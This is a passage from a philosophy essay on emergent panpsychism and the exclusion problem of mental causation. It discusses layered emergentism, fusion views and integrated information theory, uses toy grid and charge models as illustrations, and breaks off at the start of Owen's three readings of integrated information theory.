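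Some non-constitutive panpsychists willingly accept this option. Gregg Rosenberg allows high-level individuals a small downward influence on the things from which they emerge. Bruentrup (2016), in *Emergent Panpsychism*, also favours downward causation, because he thinks that a person does not really act if her particles do all the causing. Both have to deny that the micro-level is causally closed.

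Lewtas (2018), in *Passive Causation; Making Interactionism Work*, proposes a different kind of interaction. He starts from Chalmers's argument that non-physical experiences cannot have causal powers, and treats it as a constraint on how experiences could have effects rather than as proof that they have none. He argues that the only model that satisfies this constraint is one in which the experience exists passively and physical nature actively responds to it. On this model, the neurons have a power to respond to thirst and exercise it when thirst is present, without the thirst pushing anything. A rough parallel is a marble that rolls into a hollow in a table. The hollow exerts no force on the marble, but the marble would have gone elsewhere if the table had been flat.

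Lewtas applies the model to panpsychism as well as to standard property dualism, and argues that it coheres with science. Anyone who adopts it has to deny that a cause must have a power to produce its effect. The model does not seem to make closure easier to keep. If the neurons would not have fired without the thirst, their physical causes were not sufficient, whether the thirst acted on the neurons or the neurons responded to it. If they would have fired anyway, the response to the thirst was superfluous.

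It is also unclear whether passive causation is really causation. *The Impossibility of Emergent Conscious Causal Powers* (2016), an earlier paper by Lewtas, argues that emergent conscious properties cannot have causal powers if they are supposed to bring about their effects actively. If they are supposed to do so in some other way, the paper argues, emergentists end up with incompatible accounts of causation. The passive model appears to invite this second objection, since physical things would cause their effects by acting and experiences would cause theirs without acting. Lewtas himself concludes that dualists should find the model troubling.

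The remaining possibility is that the microexperiences in the person's brain suffice for the reaching and that her thirst does too. This overdetermination would not be of the benign sort, because the microexperiences do not ground the thirst. A defender can reply that it is no accident that the two causes always occur together, because the microexperiences produce the thirst. This explains why both causes are present but not why their effects match, which was already the worry about dualist overdetermination. The emergence law does not rule out the thirst's having the power to make her sneeze instead. The defender must explain the match or accept it as a brute fact, and in either case must deny that systematic overdetermination is incredible.

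Goff considers a milder form of overdetermination, in which two things play the same causal role. He is responding to Mørch's worry that emergent experience might not count as physical. Russellians count a state as physical if it realises some of the causal structure that physical scientists describe, and if all of that structure is at the micro-level, emergent experience has none left to realise. Goff replies that there are also large-scale causal patterns, which both the particles and the emergent experience might realise. Thirst and the particles, for example, would both realise the pattern that leads from dehydration to drinking. Thirst would then count as physical, but it would not obviously make a causal difference, since the particles would have realised the pattern without it.

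Goff's own solution is to reject the assumption that a new subject must have new experiences. On his "hybrid cosmopsychism," the universe is conscious, and basic laws ensure that new subjects emerge from it under certain conditions. Each subject takes over some of the phenomenal properties that the universe already had where the subject emerges. Goff illustrates this with a witch who passes her headaches on to a passer-by, who gets the very same headache rather than a similar one. The thirsty person would likewise be a new subject with an old property. Since that property belongs to the fields that physicists describe, it would continue to have the effects it had before.

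This avoids all three outcomes if the transfer makes sense. Goff needs one law to determine when subjects emerge and another to "thin out" the universe's experience, so that the person feels thirst and not the vast detail of everything in her brain. He also has to explain why the person herself does anything. As Goff recognises, one might worry that the universe-wide properties control what happens while the subjects passively experience it. In that case, the thirst would move her arm, but would have done so even if it had never become hers.

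### Two kinds of emergence law

Non-constitutive panpsychists can disagree about what produces the thirst. In one version, laws lead from microexperiences to macroexperiences, so the experiences of particles in the person's brain give rise to her thirst. Chalmers mentions Liane Gabora's theory, in which macroexperience emerges through principles for "amplifying phenomenal information." In the other, laws lead from physical states of the whole brain to macroexperiences. Chalmers suggests reading Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory in roughly this way. Tononi links states of consciousness with the degree to which a system integrates information, and if this link is a fundamental law, consciousness strongly emerges from certain physical configurations.

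Chalmers's argument applies to both versions, because in both, the thirst does not consist in something that already moves the arm. But a defender of the first version can say more in reply.

The second version is very close to property dualism. A property dualist who came to believe that electrons are conscious, but changed nothing else, would explain why people reach for water exactly as she did before. If she also denied that microexperiences play physical roles, an electron's experience might be as idle as the person's thirst, in which case she would have two problems of mental causation instead of one.

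It is also unclear why someone who holds the second version should believe in microexperience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes raise the question of why, if brute laws are to explain macro-level consciousness, those laws should not simply start from properties that involve no experience. In the second version, the laws that produce thirst already start from physical states of the brain. Goff answers a similar question by arguing that panpsychism is simpler, since it needs only one kind of fundamental property, the experiential kind, while dualism needs two. But only those who think that physical properties are themselves forms of experience can give this answer. Chalmers counts it against emergent panpsychism that it adds so many fundamental entities to the world, though he allows that it may be more elegant than substance dualism in other respects.

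The first version gives the defender a better reply to the charge of overdetermination. Many emergent panpsychists think that someone who understood the nature of the microexperiences could predict the thirst. Suppose they are right, and microexperiences with this nature and arrangement must produce thirst. Then panpsychist zombies are impossible. By Bennett's test, the thirst and the microexperiences would not overdetermine the movement, just as on the constitutive view, even though the thirst is something over and above the microexperiences.

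An emergentist who relies on contingent laws cannot give this reply, and neither can the dualist. Even where the reply is available, it does not show that the thirst is a cause. Perhaps a certain kind of fire must give off smoke, but the smoke would still not boil the kettle. Unlike the constitutive panpsychist, the emergent panpsychist cannot add that the thirst consists in things that move the arm.

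### The pairing problem

Dualists face causal difficulties besides exclusion. Spackman (2013) distinguishes Princess Elisabeth's problem from Jaegwon Kim's pairing problem, which is about what connects a particular mind with a particular body. If two guns go off at the same time and someone is killed, we can find out which gun did it by looking at where each was in relation to the victim. Now suppose that two immaterial souls become thirsty at the same moment, and one arm reaches for a glass. Neither soul is closer to the arm or points towards it, so spatial relations can't make one of them the cause rather than the other. According to the PhilPeople abstract of his 2015 essay, Kim concludes that souls cannot have the pairing relations needed to interact with bodies, because they have no position in space.

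Bruentrup thinks emergent panpsychists escape this problem because they don't have to pair spatial things with non-spatial ones. On his view, an emergent individual is new, but it has the same basic makeup as its constituents, which are concrete things with both physical and experiential properties. The thirst is where the person's brain is, and it moves her arm and not her neighbour's because nerves connect her brain to her arm.

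This seems right for views on which thirst belongs to the brain or to something else in space. But attributing experience to particles is not enough to secure this result. Chalmers notes that emergent panpsychists, like substance dualists, treat human subjects as fundamental entities, so an emergentist who posits a new subject has to say where it is. Even a location in the brain may not be enough. If the thirst fills a large region of the brain, it is no closer to the neurons that have to fire than to neighbouring ones that have to stay silent, so something besides its location must explain why it affects the right ones.

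Many dualists can also avoid Kim's problem. For a property dualist, the thirst is a property of a physical brain, so there is no non-spatial thing to pair with a body. Some substance dualists place the soul in space. Emergent panpsychism therefore has an advantage over Descartes's dualism here, but not over dualism in general.

Russellian emergentists may have an advantage with Elisabeth's problem too. If an emergent thirst acts on particles whose nature is experiential, one experience affects others, and nobody has to explain how two utterly different kinds of thing could interact. Bruentrup adds that panpsychists, unlike dualists, have a plausible account of what matter is apart from its extension and relations.

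None of this helps with exclusion, which does not depend on how similar two causes are or where they are. Two bullets that strike a victim at once can overdetermine the death even though both are metal and both have a position in space.

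## Emergent minds that act alongside their parts

Bruentrup thinks that a person's mind should change what happens among her particles, and he tries to explain how it could, instead of fitting an emergent thirst into a causally closed micro-level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his view and Gregg Rosenberg's "layered emergentism", because on both views the human mind exists alongside the micro-level subjects that produce and sustain it. The particles in a thirsty person's brain keep their simple experiences, while she also has her thirst and causal powers that the particles lack.

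### A new individual

Bruentrup begins by asking when many things make up one thing. A heap of sand does not seem to be an individual over and above its grains, whereas a dog seems to be more than a heap of cells. Bruentrup argues that a new individual is likely to emerge once the arrangement of its parts reaches a certain level of complexity. The particles already had simple versions of experience and causal powers. The new individual is one more thing that has both, and its powers go beyond the sum of the particles' powers.

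He also argues that panpsychists have a special reason to count people as fundamental. Constitutive panpsychists think that the basic constituents of the world are subjects of experience. People are subjects too, so Bruentrup concludes that they are also basic. This doesn't follow, because every basic thing could be a subject without every subject being basic. A constitutive panpsychist can say that particles are basic because nothing grounds them.

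The powers themselves give a better reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its discussion of emergent substances, a full description of how the world unfolds would have to mention any whole that makes a difference its parts do not. One need not be a panpsychist to think of people this way. In *Emergent Individuals and the Resurrection*, O'Connor and Jacobs describe human persons as biological unities with emergent mental states.

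Both Bruentrup and Rosenberg draw on Alfred North Whitehead, the most important panpsychist of the twentieth century. Whitehead thought that the world consists fundamentally of events, which he called occasions, each with a physical and a mental side. Each occasion forms out of many others, a process he summed up as "The many become one and are increased by one." If a thousand occasions contribute to a new one, the new one is the thousand and first, not just a name for the thousand taken together. Whitehead's occasions come into being and pass away, so his formula could mean only that new occasions replace old ones. Layered emergentists add that the particles' experiences continue alongside the person's.

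Whitehead also tried to explain why mentality is noticeable in animals but not in stones. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that certain functions of the occasions thwart one another in lifeless matter and average out to almost nothing, while in living bodies they are coordinated and have an appreciable effect. Similarly, the atoms in an iron nail are tiny magnets, but the nail attracts nothing while groups of them point in different directions. But a magnet's pull is only the sum of its atoms' pulls, so a constitutive panpsychist could accept Whitehead's explanation as it stands. Layered emergentists need the stronger idea that coordinated occasions produce a further thing that acts.

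### Why the person should make a difference

Bruentrup thinks people need powers of their own in order to act. A thirsty person might decide not to drink because she has to fast before an operation. On his view, she really decides only if her action results from her as a unified whole, not merely from her particles. In *Panpsychism and Causation*, Mørch (2014) calls a difficulty of this kind for constitutive panpsychists the "agent-exclusion problem".

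Timothy O'Connor, whose model of emergence Bruentrup adopts, appeals to the experience of choosing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that people seem to themselves to have the power to decide which psychological and physical influences to act on, rather than merely being places where those influences meet and resolve into behaviour. The influences might still make some choices more probable without determining which one the person makes. If this experience is accurate, the arrangement and activity of a person's parts do not fix everything she does.

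Benjamin Libet argued from experiments that the experience is inaccurate. He found that characteristic electrical activity builds up in the brain before people report having chosen to move, and took this to mean that the brain begins the action unconsciously. Most philosophers reject his interpretation. People are unreliable at timing their own conscious events, the choices in the experiments were arbitrary, and it is unclear whether the activity Libet measured helps produce the choice.

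Even if Libet was wrong, the experience of choosing may reveal little about particles. Nobody is aware of individual neurons when making a decision, so a decision made up of the activity of millions of neurons might feel just as direct as one that was not.

Downward causation is not enough for agency either. If a sudden emergent thirst made a person's arm jerk towards a glass, a whole would have changed what its parts did, but the movement would not be an action, just as a hiccup is not. Bruentrup needs to claim only that downward causation is necessary for agency. Constitutive panpsychists deny this because they think that a person makes a difference whenever the microexperiences that constitute her do. Bruentrup replies that a whole has no significant causal power if its parts do all the causing.

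### Emergence as a causal process

Jaegwon Kim, who raised the pairing problem for souls, also argued in 1999 that emergent properties have no effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument at length. Applied to thirst, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a person is thirsty, her thirst emerges from some simultaneous state of her brain, its base, which is sufficient for the thirst.
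2. If the thirst causes a later state of her brain, then the thirst is sufficient for that later state.
3. So the base is sufficient for the later state as well, and qualifies as its cause.
4. The thirst is not a link in a causal chain from the base to the later state, because the base does not *cause* the thirst.
5. Therefore, the base explains the later state without any help from the thirst.

This argument is more ambitious than the usual exclusion argument because it does not assume that the physical world is causally closed. If it succeeds, even someone who rejects closure cannot give an emergent thirst a causal role.

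O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong replied in 2005 with a different model of emergence. Philosophers had usually treated emergence as a kind of supervenience, on which the laws of nature ensure that two brains in the same physical state at a given moment have the same emergent properties at that moment. O'Connor and Wong think emergence is instead a kind of causation that takes time. They think basic physical things have familiar dispositions, like those associated with mass and charge, and an equally fundamental disposition to produce mental states jointly when organised in the right way. This disposition has no effect without that organisation.

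On this model, the particles in the person's brain cause her thirst a moment later. The thirst then acts together with her neurons to cause what happens next, which may include further mental states as well as movements. O'Connor and Wong thus reject Kim's first and fourth steps. The thirst has no simultaneous base that is sufficient for it, and it is a link in a causal chain. The earlier brain state still causes the reaching, but only through intermediate causes that include the thirst, just as the first domino in a row makes the last one fall through the dominoes in between.

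The laws of emergence might also be indeterministic. Of two brains that are physically identical at a given moment, only one might then produce thirst, and what a person feels could depend partly on what she felt before. Bruentrup emphasises that the micro-level would then not completely determine emergent minds. The reply to Kim does not depend on indeterminism, though, since the dominoes in the middle matter even when each one's fall guarantees the next.

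### A grid with downward causation

To show that downward causation is conceivable, Bruentrup describes a cellular automaton as complex as our universe. For a very long time, every large pattern in it behaves exactly as the rules for single cells predict. Then large objects occasionally appear whose behaviour diverges slightly from those rules, and each of these objects affects the cells.

A much smaller grid, with four rows and seven columns, can show what this would involve. A cell's neighbours are the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The local rule comes from the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

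Start with three cells on in an L-shape. The empty corner of the L has three neighbours on, so it comes on, and the result is a square block. Each cell in the block now has three neighbours on, and no cell outside it has more than two, so under the local rule the block would stay there unchanged for ever. Now add a law about blocks: if the cell three places to the right of a block's top right corner is off, it comes on at the next step. With "#" for a cell that is on, the first steps look like this:

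```
Start      Step 1     Step 2
.......    .......    .......
.##....    .##....    .##..#.
.#.....    .##....    .##....
.......    .......    .......
```

At step 2, a cell turns on although none of its neighbours was on, which the local rule forbids. At step 3 it turns off, as the local rule requires, and at step 4 the block turns it back on. Someone who knew only the local rule would predict every cell correctly until the block formed, but then fail to predict each flash. A glider, by contrast, never makes a cell do anything the cell's neighbours would not have made it do.

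Bruentrup suggests that if the basic rules are indeterministic, this kind of influence need not break them, because it might only shift some probabilities. For example, the rules might give an isolated cell a one in a hundred chance of coming on, and a nearby block might raise that chance to one in ten. No single flash would conflict with the rules, but the frequency of flashes would, so the rules would be false about the cell's chance of coming on.

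One might also doubt that the block does anything. In 1926, Stephen Pepper pointed out that one can write more complicated laws for the parts instead of positing emergent properties. In the grid, a law could make what a cell does depend on certain cells three and four columns away as well as on its neighbours, without mentioning blocks. Sydney Shoemaker argued similarly that particles might have latent powers that take effect only in complex surroundings. Particles would then behave differently in brains than elsewhere, but they would still be the only causes of what happens there.

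According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, O'Connor and Wong reply that emergent properties would give a simpler and more unified explanation than a long list of special conditions for particles. They also argue that in some possible cases involving chance, an explanation based only on particles would require the past to act directly on the present.

A modified version of the grid illustrates this second reply. Each new block has an even chance of acquiring a further property, E, which it then keeps, and only blocks with E make the distant cell flash. Suppose one grid's block has E and another's lacks it, and the distant cell is currently off in both. The grids match cell for cell, but the distant cell is about to flash only in the first. If the grids contain nothing but cells, this difference must come directly from earlier steps, with no present difference linking those steps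 to the flash. An emergentist can say that E is present now and causes the flash.

This is an advantage only in worlds that contain such cases. In the first version of the grid, which involves no chance, the cells' behaviour gives us little reason to prefer an emergent block to a longer rule.

### Rosenberg's natural individuals

In *The Theory of Natural Individuals*, Rosenberg gives larger individuals a causal role by revising the concept of causation. He takes from Russell the idea that physics describes only structure, and from Whitehead the idea that nothing actual can be "vacuous". He infers that physical things have an intrinsic content that physics leaves out. He then asks how such content could exist at a "middle level", as it must if people have experiences of their own.

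According to McKitrick's *Rosenberg on Causation* (2006), Rosenberg thinks that causation constrains indeterminate possibilities, rather than producing effects as we usually think. Events could go in various ways, and causes rule some of them out. *Chapter 9*, one of several online summaries of his book by readers, explains that he calls the properties that impose these constraints "effective". They are the kind of properties that physicists study.

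Rosenberg thinks there must also be "receptive" properties, since nothing can have an effect unless something is open to it. The *Summary of Gregg Rosenberg's Carrier Theory of Causation and Consciousness* describes receptivity as "the power to be affected" and compares receptive properties to a mesh that connects different individuals. Connected individuals can form a larger individual with its own causal laws.

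Another summary, *Chapter 11*, contains a toy model with one law for small individuals and another for larger ones. A simplified version needs only a row of four charges, each positive or negative. The first three charges form one small individual and the last three form another, so the two overlap. The law for small individuals is that each must contain an even number of positive charges, which leaves four possible rows:

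```
-  -  -  -
+  -  +  +
+  +  -  +
-  +  +  -
```

If the two small individuals make up a larger one, which must contain an odd number of positive charges, only the second and third rows remain. The larger individual makes a difference because it excludes two rows that the law for small individuals allowed. The two laws jointly determine which rows are possible, so the larger individual does not push the charges or change them after they have settled.

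In this theory, experience carries these properties. McKitrick explains that Rosenberg shares the Russellian view that phenomenal properties underlie physical dispositions. Rosenberg adds that an individual's experiencing carries its receptivity. A thirsty person would then be a large individual whose receptivity binds together many events in her brain, and her experience would be her openness to them. Rosenberg thus explains middle-level experience by holding that experience is found wherever there is a receptive individual, however large or small.

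Rosenberg (2004), in *A Place for Consciousness*, aims to give consciousness an important causal role without making it either physical or something that interacts with the physical. The larger individual in the toy model does not intervene from outside, but it has something to determine only because the law for small individuals leaves four rows open. If that law had left only one row open, the larger individual would have either had nothing to determine or conflicted with the law. For a person to make a difference in this way, the laws for particles must leave open some of what happens in her brain, so Rosenberg cannot accept closure at the micro-level.

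McKitrick finds Rosenberg's metaphysics too speculative and its implications for the place of consciousness in nature disappointing. The toy model lends some support to the first complaint. *Chapter 11* acknowledges that different receptive connections and causal laws can fit the same observable regularity. A physicist who saw only the two remaining rows could say that the outer charges are always positive and the inner two always differ, without suspecting there was a larger individual.

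### An answer to the trilemma?

Chalmers argued that on any non-constitutive view, the thirst is idle, overdetermines the reaching or interferes with physics. O'Connor and Wong's model appears at first to offer a fourth possibility. If each step in the process is certain to lead to the next, the brain state just before the thirst is a sufficient physical cause of the reaching, as closure requires. The thirst is not idle, because the brain state causes the reaching only by producing the thirst. It doesn't overdetermine the reaching either, because it and the earlier brain state are successive steps in the same process.

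But the same difficulty arises one step later, when the thirst exists and is about to have an effect. O'Connor and Wong have to say that the brain's physical state at that moment is not enough to cause what follows, just as the local rule is not enough to make the distant cell flash. A defender of closure can require a sufficient physical cause at every stage of the process, and the model is incompatible with that requirement.

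Layered emergentists therefore accept interactionism. Once they have given up closure, they can use O'Connor and Wong's account to explain how emergent thirst has effects, which Kim's argument had seemed to rule out. Neuroscience could also refute layered emergentism in a way that it could not refute constitutive panpsychism, because powers that particles lack should in principle make an observable difference.

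Panpsychism's contribution to this account of mental causation is less clear. O'Connor and Wong are not panpsychists, and in their model a thirst would act on neurons in the same way whether or not particles had experiences. Bruentrup attributes experience to particles for other reasons. He thinks that their experience explains what matter is, and that minds could emerge from wholly mindless matter only by what he calls "superstrong" emergence. These may be good reasons to prefer his view to dualism, but they do not help explain how a thirst moves an arm.

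The model also leaves open whether the person reaches *because of how thirst feels*. Property E would make the distant cell flash whether E was a feeling of thirst, a feeling of warmth or no feeling at all. Bruentrup recognises this kind of problem, noting that some philosophers would say real mental causation requires the content of a person's mental states, and not merely the person, to have effects.

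Bruentrup considers a reply based on Donald Davidson's view that whole events are causes and that it is a mistake to ask which of their properties do the causing. Without its feel, the thirst would have been a different event and would have caused a different reaching. Ernest Sosa objected to Davidson's view with the example of a loud shot that kills someone. The loudness seems irrelevant to the death, since the shot would have been just as fatal with a silencer. Davidson answered that a quiet shot would have been a different shot and would have caused a different death. But by that standard, almost any property of a cause is causally efficacious. Bruentrup agrees with Sosa that this includes too many properties, and he offers no better reply. He writes that the problem of mental causation "seems all but intractable", and that no position in the philosophy of mind has a fully convincing answer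 to it.

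## Fusion views, on which the parts lose their independence

Layered emergentists have to give up closure because, on their view, the particles in a thirsty person's brain still have all their own experiences and powers when her thirst begins to act. Other emergent panpsychists think that the particles' experiences do not survive, because they merge into a larger experience. Mørch compares this to small drops of water merging into a large one. She points out that the small drops then no longer exist, so the large drop is not a further thing beside them. She and William Seager have independently defended views of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "fusionism".

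### Humphreys's account of fusion

In *How Properties Emerge*, Humphreys (1997) develops the general idea without relying on panpsychism and offers a solution to a generalised exclusion argument, which applies to more than mental properties. If the lowest-level properties do all the causal work, then chemical and biological properties do none, and neither do most of the properties that physicists study.

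His account concerns property instances, such as a particular object's having a particular charge at a particular time. Suppose that at one moment object *a* has property P and object *b* has property Q. If these two instances fuse, then a moment later the pair has a new property, R:

```
P(a) * Q(b)   becomes   R(a + b)
 (time 1)                (time 2)
```

The asterisk stands for fusion, which Humphreys considers a real physical operation rather than just a way of describing things. R belongs to a higher level than P and Q, and its effects are not P's effects combined with Q's. P and Q no longer exist as separate instances, and some of their causal powers are lost, though the objects *a* and *b* may well survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Emergent Properties*, Humphreys thinks the operation usually just strings properties together, in which case they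 keep their identity and nothing emerges.

Humphreys later treated fusion as a special case of a broader kind of emergence, in which one thing turns into another that obeys different laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of the muon, a particle without parts that quickly decays into an electron and two neutrinos. The muon no longer exists after the decay, so it can't compete with the electron as a cause of what the electron does next.

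Kim's argument against emergent properties assumes that each has a base that exists at the same time and is sufficient for it. Like O'Connor and Wong, Humphreys rejects this assumption, but for a different reason. In their model, the particles produce the thirst and carry on as before, while in his, the base *becomes* the emergent property.

Wong objects that the loss of the base is a serious problem. Neuroscientists find that mental states occur together with particular brain states. If a person's thirst were a fusion of those brain states, they should disappear when she becomes thirsty, and they don't. The brain might also need the lost properties in order to work. Manafu (2015), in *The Prospects for Fusion Emergence*, reports Humphreys's reply that only some of a system's properties fuse and the rest keep it running. A quantity might even fuse in part and leave a remainder. Manafu suspects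 that this is ad hoc, since Humphreys gives no independent reason why the properties that can fuse should be just the ones a system can do without.

It is also unclear how often fusion happens. Humphreys's clearest example is quantum entanglement, although Kronz and Tiehen, in *Emergence and Quantum Mechanics*, find substantial limitations in the proposal. His main chemical example is the covalent bond, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons that spread over the whole molecule. He contrasts it with the ionic bond, in which oppositely charged ions attract each other but remain distinct. Manafu replies that nearly all bonds lie somewhere between these extremes, and that chemists have no principled place to draw the line. But fusion does not seem to be a matter of degree. Fusionists about consciousness face a similar difficulty, since a person can fall asleep gradually, but it is hard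 to see how a particle could gradually cease to be a subject.

### Seager's partless experience

Unlike Humphreys, panpsychists can answer Wong by saying that the microexperiences fuse while the brain states that neuroscientists observe remain. Seager (2010) takes this line in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*.

Seager first considers the idea that consciousness adds up as mass does. A rock gets its mass from its particles, and each particle counts only once, even if it belongs to many overlapping parts of the rock. He objects that nobody can say how a hundred separate feelings would add up to one, and that even if they did, the total would have no distinctive role. Similarly, once we know the masses and positions of a rock's particles, we know everything about its gravitational pull, and the rock's own mass adds nothing.

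He therefore proposes "combinatorial infusion", in which the microexperiences pass their character on to a new experience and lose their own identity in doing so. He calls the new experience a "large simple", meaning that it has a kind of extent but no parts. Space, as Newton conceived it, is an example. It contains regions, but nobody could remove one, and space does not get its properties from how its regions interact.

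Space did not form out of anything, so Seager uses another model for the process of infusion, the black hole of classical physics. Any kind of matter can collapse into a black hole, but afterwards only three properties characterise it: mass, angular momentum and electric charge. Physicists can calculate its mass and charge from what collapsed, but the matter no longer exists as a collection of separate things. Seager concludes that a new whole can arise from its constituents in an intelligible way and also replace them. Real black holes may not behave quite like this, but he needs only a clear model of the kind of combination he has in mind.

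A black hole is a rather poor model of a stream of consciousness in one respect. It retains almost no trace of what formed it, whereas a thirsty person feels her dry mouth, sees the glass and hears the traffic outside all at once. Newtonian space is a better model of this variety within a single thing, but it doesn't help explain how such a thing could form.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seager holds in his later work that the conscious brain has no parts. This is hard to believe, since surgeons can cut the brain. He is more cautious in the 2010 paper, where he sees little evidence of physical infusion in the brain and suggests that a fused experience might instead accompany an ordinary process such as the synchronised firing of many neurons.

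### Mørch's dependent parts

In Mørch's version, the conscious brain keeps its parts after fusion, but they now exist because the brain does, whereas before fusion the brain existed because of them. A part of the person's experience replaces the experience that belonged to a particle alone, and that part now underlies the particle's behaviour.

Mørch's view resembles Goff's grounding by subsumption on a smaller scale, since any experiential nature a particle in the brain has is an aspect of the person's. But the conscious brain has to become a whole, whereas Goff's universe always was one. In her thesis, Mørch presents this combination as a causal process and an alternative to both constitution and radical emergence.

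Both versions are therefore non-constitutive. The microexperiences cause the thirst, and they cannot ground it because they do not exist alongside it.

### How fusion answers the exclusion argument

Suppose that microexperiences play the charge role, as Russellian panpsychists believe. A fusionist can then explain the thirsty person's reaching in five steps:

1. At first, each charged particle in the relevant part of her brain has its own microexperience, which makes it attract and repel other particles.
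2. These microexperiences fuse into one experience, which includes her thirst.
3. The particles still attract and repel one another, so something must still play the charge role, and only the new experience is available to play it.
4. The new experience therefore makes ions cross the membranes of her neurons, and so moves her arm.
5. No separate microexperiences remain that could cause the same movement, so nothing competes with the new experience.

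Seager puts the last point simply. Since the new state "is what remains", it has to be the cause of what happens next.

The earlier microexperiences also cause the reaching, but only because they turned into the experience that moved her arm. Unlike O'Connor and Wong, the fusionist does not have to say whether the brain state that accompanies the thirst would be sufficient for the reaching without the thirst. After fusion, the fused experience underlies the brain's physical structure, and together they make up one broadly physical state. There is therefore a sufficient physical cause at every stage, as some defenders of closure demand, provided that "physical" is used in its broad sense.

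The microexperiences might have moved the arm if they had never fused, but this does not make the case one of overdetermination, which requires two causes that both actually operate. Similarly, when a substitute goalkeeper saves a shot, the goalkeeper she replaced might have saved it too, but played no part in the save.

Fusion raises a different worry. Imagine a brain exactly like the thirsty person's except that its microexperiences don't fuse. If the unfused microexperiences would move the brain's particles in the same way, the resulting creature would reach for the glass and say "I'm thirsty", although no one would feel thirst. In that case, the real person's thirst still causes her to reach and speak, which epiphenomenalists deny, but it makes no difference to what she does.

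### Are the powers new?

Humphreys holds that fusion produces new causal powers. But if a conscious brain behaves exactly as physicists would predict from the particles that went into it, it is hard to see which powers are new. In that case, the fused experience has only taken over powers that the microexperiences already had, as a merged company takes over its predecessors' contracts.

That may be all a fusionist about the mind needs, since a person's thirst could be responsible for her reaching without making her neurons break the laws of physics. But the fusionist has to explain why a unified experience, so unlike the simple ones it replaced, should make every particle do exactly what its own microexperience would have made it do. The laws of fusion might have had a different result. Mørch's worry about overdetermination, that two sets of laws would have to match for no apparent reason,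 therefore also applies when a unified experience replaces the simple ones.

Seager's black hole suggests a partial answer. Its charge is the total charge of what fell in, and perhaps the new experience likewise preserves whatever gave the old ones their powers. But a black hole preserves only totals, while in a brain it also matters where the charges are, since whether a neuron fires depends on which side of its membrane the ions are on. A fused experience that kept only the brain's total charge couldn't make the right muscles contract.

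Mørch's version does better here, because each particle keeps a corresponding part of the larger experience. A fusion view without new behaviour respects closure in the broad sense but violates it at the micro-level, because a person's experience is neither at that level nor grounded there. This violation has no observable consequences, so even an experimenter who tracked every ion in the brain would find nothing unusual.

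Alternatively, fused brains might behave differently. Mørch considers this in response to what she regards as the main problem with fusion, that the brain shows no clear sign of it, since its particles don't seem to disappear into anything. If large systems had genuinely new physical properties or behaviour, their fused intrinsic nature could explain them, and fusion would have a physical counterpart. This view is testable, because some ions in a conscious brain would have to move in ways that the laws established for simpler systems did not predict, even when we took all their neighbours into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a risk for emergentists of every kind, and cites David Papineau's argument that neuroscientists and cell biologists have found no sign of such new causal powers.

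### The thirst as a quiddity of the brain

Fusion challenges the second premise of Chalmers's argument, that an ungrounded thirst lies outside the broadly physical network. A fused experience is ungrounded, but it plays physical roles, so it is a quiddity and belongs to the network.

Mørch points out that an emergent experience does not automatically get such a role. If microexperiences already underlie all the physical structure in the brain, and no new structure appears when the thirst does, then the thirst has nothing to underlie. It could gain a role in two ways. On the testable version of the view, the brain might acquire new physical properties, which the thirst could underlie. On the version without new behaviour, the microexperiences might lose their roles and the larger experience could take them over. Chalmers's second premise is false on both versions, but only the first version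 gives up closure of the ordinary kind.

The second option raises a problem that fusionists might have hoped to avoid. If a person's experience underlies the whole microphysical structure of part of her brain, it should be as complicated as that structure. Mørch holds that it must have a part for every particle. Thirst doesn't seem that complicated, and neither does anything else a person feels or sees. Constitutive panpsychists face the same mismatch between experience and the brain, but fusionists cannot explain it by appealing to the microexperiences, which on their view no longer exist. They have to say either that a person's experience contains far more than she notices, or that the fused experience is not quite the one she knows by introspection. In the second case, the experience that moves her arm may not be the thirst she reports.

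### Integrated information and the conscious whole

A fusionist who posits no new behaviour needs some other physical sign of when microexperiences fuse. Mørch finds one in Tononi's integrated information theory, which Christof Koch later joined him in defending. Tononi and Koch write the amount of integrated information in a system as Φ (phi).

"Information" here means the extent to which a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. To measure how integrated this information is, we divide the system in two and see how much is lost. The actual calculation is complicated, but two lamps illustrate the principle. Each lamp is either on or off, and at every step it takes on the *other* lamp's previous state. If we know the present state of both, we can predict which of four possible states the pair will be in next, so we have two bits of information. If we cut the connection,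 we can't predict either lamp's next state from its own present state, so both bits are lost. Now suppose that each lamp copies its own previous state instead. We can still predict the pair's next state, but dividing the pair loses no information, so the information is not integrated.

The theory also has a rule of maximality, under which a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it, including its own parts and any larger system to which it belongs. A proton has a little integrated information, so on its own it would have a simple experience. If it becomes part of a brain system with much more integrated information, that system is conscious and the proton is not.

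On a fusion view, when the thirsty person drinks, some of the hydrogen in the water may end up in the neurons that underlie her consciousness, and any microexperience that came with it would then give way to hers. Mørch points out that a brain could have maximal Φ without any new physical behaviour, so a peak in Φ could mark fusion even if every particle went on obeying the usual laws. The proposal depends on integrated information theory, which is controversial, and it explains when fusion occurs better than why the particles behave the same way afterwards.

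The rule of maximality is also a problem for Russellians, who need experience to be intrinsic. In an argument Seager discusses, Theodore Sider notes that a rock minus one molecule has everything it takes to be a rock, but we do not count it as a second rock because it is part of a larger one. Whether something is a rock therefore depends partly on its surroundings. If consciousness obeys a similar rule, it depends on surroundings too, and Sider concludes that it is not intrinsic.

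A fusionist can reply by distinguishing what a property consists in from what causes it. Seager notes that an intrinsic property can have an outside cause. Perhaps the larger system's greater Φ causes the smaller experiences to merge, and the resulting experience is intrinsic once it exists. But this reply has the odd consequence that connecting the thirsty person's brain to a network with slightly higher Φ would merge her experience into the network's, even if the connection hardly affected her neurons and her arm kept moving towards the glass.

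### Integrated information and exclusion

Owen (2020), in *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness*, examines separately how the integrated information theory fares with mental causation. Its defenders can't treat consciousness as idle, because they hold that whatever exists must have causal power. Owen distinguishes three ways of understanding the theory:

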